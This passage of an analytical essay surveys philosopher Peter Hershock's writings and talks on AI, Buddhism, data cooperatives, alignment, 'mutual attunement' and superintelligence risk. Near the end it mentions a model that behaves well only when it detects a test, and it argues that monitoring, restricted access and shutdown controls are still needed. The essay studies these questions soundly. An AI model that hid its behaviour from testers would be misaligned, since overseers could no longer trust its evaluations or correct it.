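Since strikes can't go on for ever, Hershock also suggested a tax on data extraction. He compared extraction to felling a forest because it destroys the relationships that attention had sustained. Companies would pay the tax first, and perhaps heavy users too, whatever they were doing online. He had just told the hosts that families in the Philippines use social media to stay together when members work abroad, and a tax that ignores content would charge them for doing so.

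### Who decides what data is for

Hershock's most developed proposal is the data cooperative, an idea he credits to Alex Pentland of MIT. The AITEC host says it appears near the end of the 2021 book, so it was not a response to chatbots. Everyone would have the right to keep the data they produce, deposit it in a cooperative of their choice, like savings in a credit union, and vote on how it is used. Algorithms would be sent to the data, which would stay where it is stored.

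Suppose 50,000 people in Honolulu deposit their search histories, shopping records and sleep data in one cooperative. A hospital wants to know whether bad sleep is an early sign of heart disease. It sends the cooperative a program to analyze the data, the members vote to accept it, and the program runs on the cooperative's computers. The hospital receives a table showing how often heart disease followed different patterns of sleep, but no individual records. When an advertiser and a weapons company apply, the members turn them down.

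Results can still reveal an individual's data. If a program reports that 100 members earn $50,000 on average, and then that the average without one woman is $49,500, anyone can work out that she earns $99,500. The cooperative would have to restrict combinations of questions as well as vote on each question. Generative AI makes this harder, because a model trained on members' messages may retain phrases from them, and members who later change their minds can't easily have those phrases removed.

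Hershock's call for a universal right to one's own data is also hard to reconcile with his philosophy, which denies that individuals are the basic unit of ethics. A message between two friends, for example, concerns both of them, and they might join different cooperatives. He calls the world's data a "relational commons", a record of what has mattered to people, which should benefit all of humanity. That idea fits his view of relations better than ownership does, but it makes it less clear why each person may withhold a share of the data. Cooperatives are a reasonable compromise, since their members at least have to decide together.

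Hershock hopes they would also change the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2020 he had compared it to the imperial Great Game. On The Good Robot he compared it to a chess endgame, which can end only in checkmate or stalemate. Chinese leaders see a chance to take their rightful place after a century of humiliation by foreign powers, and Americans see another Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that frightened them into the space race. A win for either side would lock in its values everywhere. He thinks it would be just as bad for the world to split into separate systems, with each region locking in its own values.

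If people controlled their data, both governments would have to ask for it and would compete to show that their algorithms did some good. Hershock expects that many people would refuse military uses. He is especially worried about armed forces that want machines to decide in milliseconds what people take seconds or minutes to decide.

But the two governments would first have to grant these rights, and each has a reason to wait for the other. Hershock himself says that China's government regards data as ultimately the state's. Armies can also train many of their systems on satellite images and data from their own sensors, which no cooperative would hold. McInerney's question had also mentioned the Chips Act, an American law to support domestic chip-making, but Hershock's answer was entirely about data. A country can also fall behind because it can't get enough chips.

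## Talks of 2025 and 2026: alignment, human agency and superintelligence

In February 2025 Hershock was still giving interviews about his 2021 book. The 72-minute podcast that shares the book's title is a New Books Network interview, which the podcast app Metacast dates to 21 February. According to the episode description, which summarises the book and gives little detail about the conversation, Hershock draws on Confucian and Socratic philosophy as well as Buddhism to show what people have stopped noticing after a long history of remaking themselves with technologies of control.

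His conversation with Alex Sarkissian, a startup founder who became a Buddhist chaplain, is more informative. AI and Faith released a podcast episode, its 24th, and also published Sarkissian's written account. Both include the question "Am I being present in a way that matters most?", so they may come from a single conversation. Neither is dated. The written account calls the 2021 book Hershock's latest, although he published another in 2023, and it doesn't mention the organisation that he and Sarkissian launched in August 2025, so they probably spoke before that launch, perhaps well before it.

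### Awakening without effort

Hershock told Sarkissian that AI has a legitimate place in Buddhist scholarship and practice. It can translate texts quickly, and together with brain imaging it might help people find better ways to meditate. He worries about a future in which engineers produce spiritual experiences and nobody has to work for them. That would resemble the god realm, his image for digital hedonism, where life is too pleasant for awakening. Buddhist tradition holds that human life has about the right balance of comfort and trouble for awakening.

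Suppose a woman meditates with a headband that beeps when her mind wanders. She still has to bring her attention back, so she is still practising. Hershock's warning applies to a more advanced headband, which might stimulate her brain until she felt calm and at one with everything. She would enjoy the feeling, but she wouldn't have learned anything that helps her when her son shouts at her that evening.

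It applies less well to effort in general. The nonprofit 84000 uses machine translation to help turn the 230,000 pages of the Tibetan Buddhist canon into English, according to Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future*. People who read the translations don't have to spend years learning Tibetan, and few Buddhists would say that this puts awakening out of their reach. Juewei Shi, a Buddhist nun who once developed AI for Singapore's government, objects to such tools for a different reason, that their output can be poetic and persuasive without being true. Someone with two jobs and a sick parent may already have too much friction in her life, and an AI that filled in her forms could bring her closer to the balance Hershock describes. He doesn't say how to tell which efforts people need to keep.

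He also warned Sarkissian of "digital eugenics", in which people are programmed to be a certain way instead of developing on their own. The label is harsh, since eugenicists sterilised people by force, but his example is good. Buddhists long treated women as subordinate to men, and AI and Faith reports that he used this to show the danger of building any era's morality into technology. A perfect digital tutor built by medieval monks, for example, would have taught children that women rank below men.

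However, monks handed that idea down for centuries without machines, and AI developers replace their models far more often than monasteries revise their rules. So a bad value might not last as long in software as in scripture. For his argument to work, Hershock must also claim that children who grew up with the tutor would no longer want to change it.

### The Initiative and the meeting in Dharamsala

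In August 2025 Hershock became one of the five public leaders of the Buddhism & AI Initiative. He had met its co-founder Chris Scammell, a former chief operating officer of the AI safety startup Conjecture, through the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. The institute also provided the Initiative's first funding. Scammell's launch post, *The Buddhism & AI Initiative*, describes the project as an attempt to get Buddhists "up to speed" on AI. About half of the world's 600 million Buddhists live in China, and he hopes they can help make peace between rival powers. But he thinks Buddhists are much less prepared than the Catholic Church to join debates on governing AI.

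The Buddhism & AI Initiative planned to map existing work, imagine good futures, and then find money for the most promising projects. Through it, Hershock also became associated with the Future of Life Institute, which was behind an open letter condemning the pursuit of superintelligence. In 2020 he had set superintelligence aside as a remote concern.

Hershock and Scammell went to Dharamsala, India, that October for the 39th Mind & Life Dialogue, part of a series that has brought scientists and Buddhists together since 1987. The Office of the Dalai Lama's *Mind & Life Dialogue XXXIX* (2025) gives the dates as 14 to 16 October and says each speaker had ten minutes. Hershock spoke in a session on how human minds are entangled with artificial ones, and the Mind & Life Institute's *Minds, Artificial Intelligence, and Ethics* offers a video and transcript of it. Scammell's *Compassion at the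 Frontier* (2025) quotes a long passage from Hershock's talk.

In that passage Hershock repeats that people lose their exit rights once a tool is everywhere. He adds that AI, unlike every earlier technology, does more than passively amplify what people value. He calls it "an active agential partner" and a "karmic accelerator", meaning it acts on people's values and intentions and so brings about their consequences sooner.

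Turning to freedom, Hershock objected to companies' promise of a world in which machines anticipate what people want, so that people don't even have to choose. Effort, he said, is one of the *pāramitās*, the perfections that a bodhisattva practises to awaken for the sake of all beings. The systems meant to deliver this world also work by capturing attention. He argued that without freedom of attention, people can't have true freedom of intention, and that without freedom of intention, every other freedom is "illusory or impossible".

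The middle of this argument is strong. A man who opens his phone to ring his mother, sees a football clip and puts the phone down forty minutes later without calling her has not decided against it. But freedom of attention comes in degrees, and losing some of it doesn't eliminate other freedoms. A distracted voter can still vote a government out, which a prisoner with excellent concentration may be unable to do. Freedom of attention also depends on other freedoms, since people need free time and some security before they can train their attention.

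Anat Perry, a psychologist on the same panel, described an online therapy company that let its therapists take suggestions from a chatbot. Clients rated the AI-generated answers as more empathic and helpful than human ones until they learned where the answers came from. Perry concluded that human attention may be valuable because people have so little of it to give. Hershock (2026) later made a similar point in *Intimacy as a Quality of Attending*, writing that attention shows what we care about. He also says that the attention economy is becoming an "attachment economy" as people turn to chatbots for friendship and romance.

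Other speakers were wary of his sort of language. Thupten Jinpa, the Dalai Lama's English translator, urged people never to attribute sentience to a machine, because doing so could lead them to dehumanise one another. The linguist Emily Bender wanted to drop the term "artificial intelligence". She recalls in *Reflecting on "AI" in the Himalayan foothills* (2025) that some speakers used it to mean ChatGPT and others to mean imagined future minds, and that a monastic in the audience finally asked, "What is AI?" She prefers "automation", which leads people to ask who is automating what, and why.

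Hershock can answer Jinpa, since something can act on people without feeling anything, as a virus does. Bender's challenge is harder for him to answer. If a betting app learns that a man gambles when he is lonely and sends him an offer on Sunday nights, calling the software his partner draws attention away from the firm that profits. Hershock's own idea of a technology includes the firm, so he could make the same point, but the word "partner" doesn't help him make it.

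### Why he calls alignment "the worst thing possible"

Hershock discussed AI alignment in an interview with Religion News Service around the time of the Dharamsala meeting. He said that, from a Buddhist perspective, "aligning with human interests is the worst thing possible". He pointed to Gaza, Ukraine, domestic violence, hunger and climate disruption, and said people had work to do on themselves before aligning AI with "us".

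At Harvard in 2020, Hershock had already objected to aligning machines with current human values. In January 2025, in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, he distinguished the alignment *problem* from the alignment *predicament*, which explains his later answer. Engineers work on the problem, which is to make AI deliver what its designers and users want. The predicament is that people's values conflict, and AI amplifies both the values and the conflicts. If two hostile countries each get a perfectly obedient AI, both have solved the problem, but the predicament may be worse.

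That example supports him, but his remark confuses what people do with what is in their interest. Families in Gaza and Ukraine have an interest in not being bombed, and hungry children have an interest in eating. An AI that served those interests would oppose most of the things on his list. "The worst thing possible" is also an exaggeration, because an AI that served only one dictator, or nobody at all, would be worse. He could have made the more Buddhist objection that *human* interests leave out animals. Buddhists aim to end the suffering of all sentient beings, and people kill billions of animals for food.

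People who work on alignment can also reply that much of their work aims at what people would want on reflection, not at how they now behave. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind who spoke in another Mind & Life Institute session that week, had distinguished in 2020 between aligning AI with a person's instructions, with the preferences their behaviour reveals, with the preferences they would have if they were informed and rational, and with their interests or values. If a man buys wine every Friday but wishes he didn't, a shopping service that follows his behaviour offers him a discount on Friday afternoon, while one that follows his considered preference doesn't show him wine. Hershock's complaints about the attention economy are almost all about services that follow behaviour, so he and these researchers partly agree.

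Hershock would still have two good answers. The first is that reflection doesn't remove every conflict, because thoughtful people disagree about abortion, or about how much the living owe to future generations. Gabriel accepts this, and looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all regard as fair. The second is that people find out what they value by living with others and making mistakes, so a machine that works out their considered values for them takes over the process that changes them. This more interesting answer gives developers a reason to allow for people's values changing in ways they didn't expect, though it doesn't show that aiming at considered values is bad.

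It is less clear what anyone should do in the meantime. Hershock wants people to improve first, but companies are already training models and have to choose what to train them towards.

### From control to attunement

SOAS, a London university that specialises in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, announced a lecture by Hershock for 15 October 2026. There are two versions of the abstract. The earlier one appears in a June listing on Interesting Talks, *Generative AI, Agency, and the Imperative of Virtuosity*. According to this version, the lecture would first criticise the habit of treating agents as separate individuals and offer a relational account instead. It would then discuss the "agential tradeoffs" between people and AI, bringing together evolutionary theory and Buddhist teaching on liberation.

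A man who has quarrelled with his sister might ask a chatbot to write his apology, change two words and send it. He gets a better letter in less time, but he hasn't had to work out what he did wrong. If agency belongs to individuals, the main question is whether he or the chatbot wrote the letter. On Hershock's relational account, we would also ask what has happened between him and his sister, who may now forgive him for something he hasn't understood. This account seems better at explaining what is lost, but it is less useful when someone has to answer for harm, because a court must decide whether the user or the company is responsible.

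SOAS's lecture listing for *Generative AI, agency, and the imperative of virtuosity* uses the later version of Hershock's abstract, which says more about generative AI and how it is new. In it, he proposes replacing the "control-and-constrain approach to AI alignment" with "a collaborative and creative process of mutual attunement". He bases this on ideas about collective intelligence and coevolution, in which species shape each other's development. The earlier version lacks this wording and does not directly challenge alignment research. On 26 November, SOAS's page still described the lecture in the future tense, so it does not confirm that Hershock gave it. No recording seems to be public.

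He had been moving in this direction for about a year. The abstract for an undated University of Virginia talk takes a "coevolutionary" approach to human–AI interdependence. He was to speak at American University on 23 October 2025 (the date given in the university's *The 26th McDowell Conference*) on aligning AI with "human intentional freedom". He was still willing then to use the word "align", provided the target was people's ability to form their own intentions.

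Coevolution is a risky model for the attunement Hershock wants. Bees and flowers coevolved to their mutual benefit, but cuckoos also coevolved with the smaller birds whose nests they use, and those birds lose their chicks. A video feed and its viewers also adjust to each other every day, and Hershock has criticised that relationship since 2019. Attunement therefore needs a standard for telling good adjustment from bad, as well as mutual adjustment.

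His January 2025 essay supplies part of one. In it, he asks designers to support intelligent human practices instead of gradually replacing them with smart services, to favour concentration over distraction, to promote freedom of attention and intention, and to create settings in which people can cultivate virtuosity through effort. A company that makes a writing assistant for students could act on this by having the assistant ask a student for her main point before it offers a sentence, and give less help as she improves. Every few months, the company could have some students write without the assistant. If their essays got worse, the company would change the product, even if students liked it and used it more. Few companies test what their customers can do without their products.

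The proposal is much vaguer about conflict. If a user wants help emptying his grandmother's bank account, a model that adapts to him will help him steal more effectively, and a model that refuses is under a constraint, whatever its developer calls it. Family members who share an assistant may also want different things from it. Hershock relies on improvisation for such cases, as he does for conflicts between ethical traditions, but a developer has to decide how to handle them before the product reaches millions of homes.

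Attunement also depends on honest signals, as when two musicians adjust to what they hear each other play. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would seem perfectly attuned to its testers, so they would still need monitoring, restricted access and a way to shut it down. Parents who are attuned to a small child still lock the medicine cabinet. Attunement makes more sense as an aim for the whole relationship between people and AI than as a substitute for control, although the SOAS abstract calls it an alternative.

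Other Buddhists are working on similar ideas with engineers. Softmax, a startup co-founded by former Twitch chief executive Emmett Shear, pursues "organic alignment", in which AI agents discover their own values. The Center for the Study of Apparent Selves, in Nepal, proposes training AI on a version of the bodhisattva vow so that it aims at the good of all sentient life. That would answer the criticism that human interests are too narrow, but it would also fix the AI's purpose in advance, which is hard to reconcile with Hershock's objection to building any era's morality into AI. Tricycle listed Hershock and Softmax researcher Lars Sandved-Smith for its March 2026 panel on "right relationship" with AI. The announcement said the right relationship might be to refrain from using AI at all, an option that "mutual attunement" seems to leave out.

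### Superintelligence as an existential risk

Hershock's treatment of superintelligence has also changed. In 2020 he said it might be 50 to 1,000 years away. In his January 2025 essay, he still used "existential risk" to describe the attention economy, with a timescale of one or two decades. That October, the abstract in American University's *Peter D. Hershock, East-West Center* called "the existential risks posed by artificial superintelligence" undeniable.

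That is a single phrase in an abstract, and he gave no new forecast. He may have changed his mind about the timing, or decided that even a distant danger of this size deserves a mention. His new colleagues could have influenced him either way. AI's progress is reason enough for the change. By late 2026, AI systems can outdo leading experts on some hard mathematical problems and carry out long programming jobs on their own. They are not superintelligent across most tasks, but a forecast range that extends to a thousand years has become hard to defend.

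The title of the American University talk asks whether AI is an "existential risk or evolutionary opportunity", and in the abstract Hershock hopes to turn the risk into an opportunity. This works for the dangers he usually discusses. People who notice how much their phones shape their lives can change how they live and may be wiser for it. It works much less well for superintelligence, if the danger is that machines kill everyone or take control permanently. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs was an evolutionary opportunity for mammals, but the dinosaurs it killed had no chance to learn from it. People need controls in place before a disaster of that kind, including some of the constraints that Hershock hopes attunement will replace.
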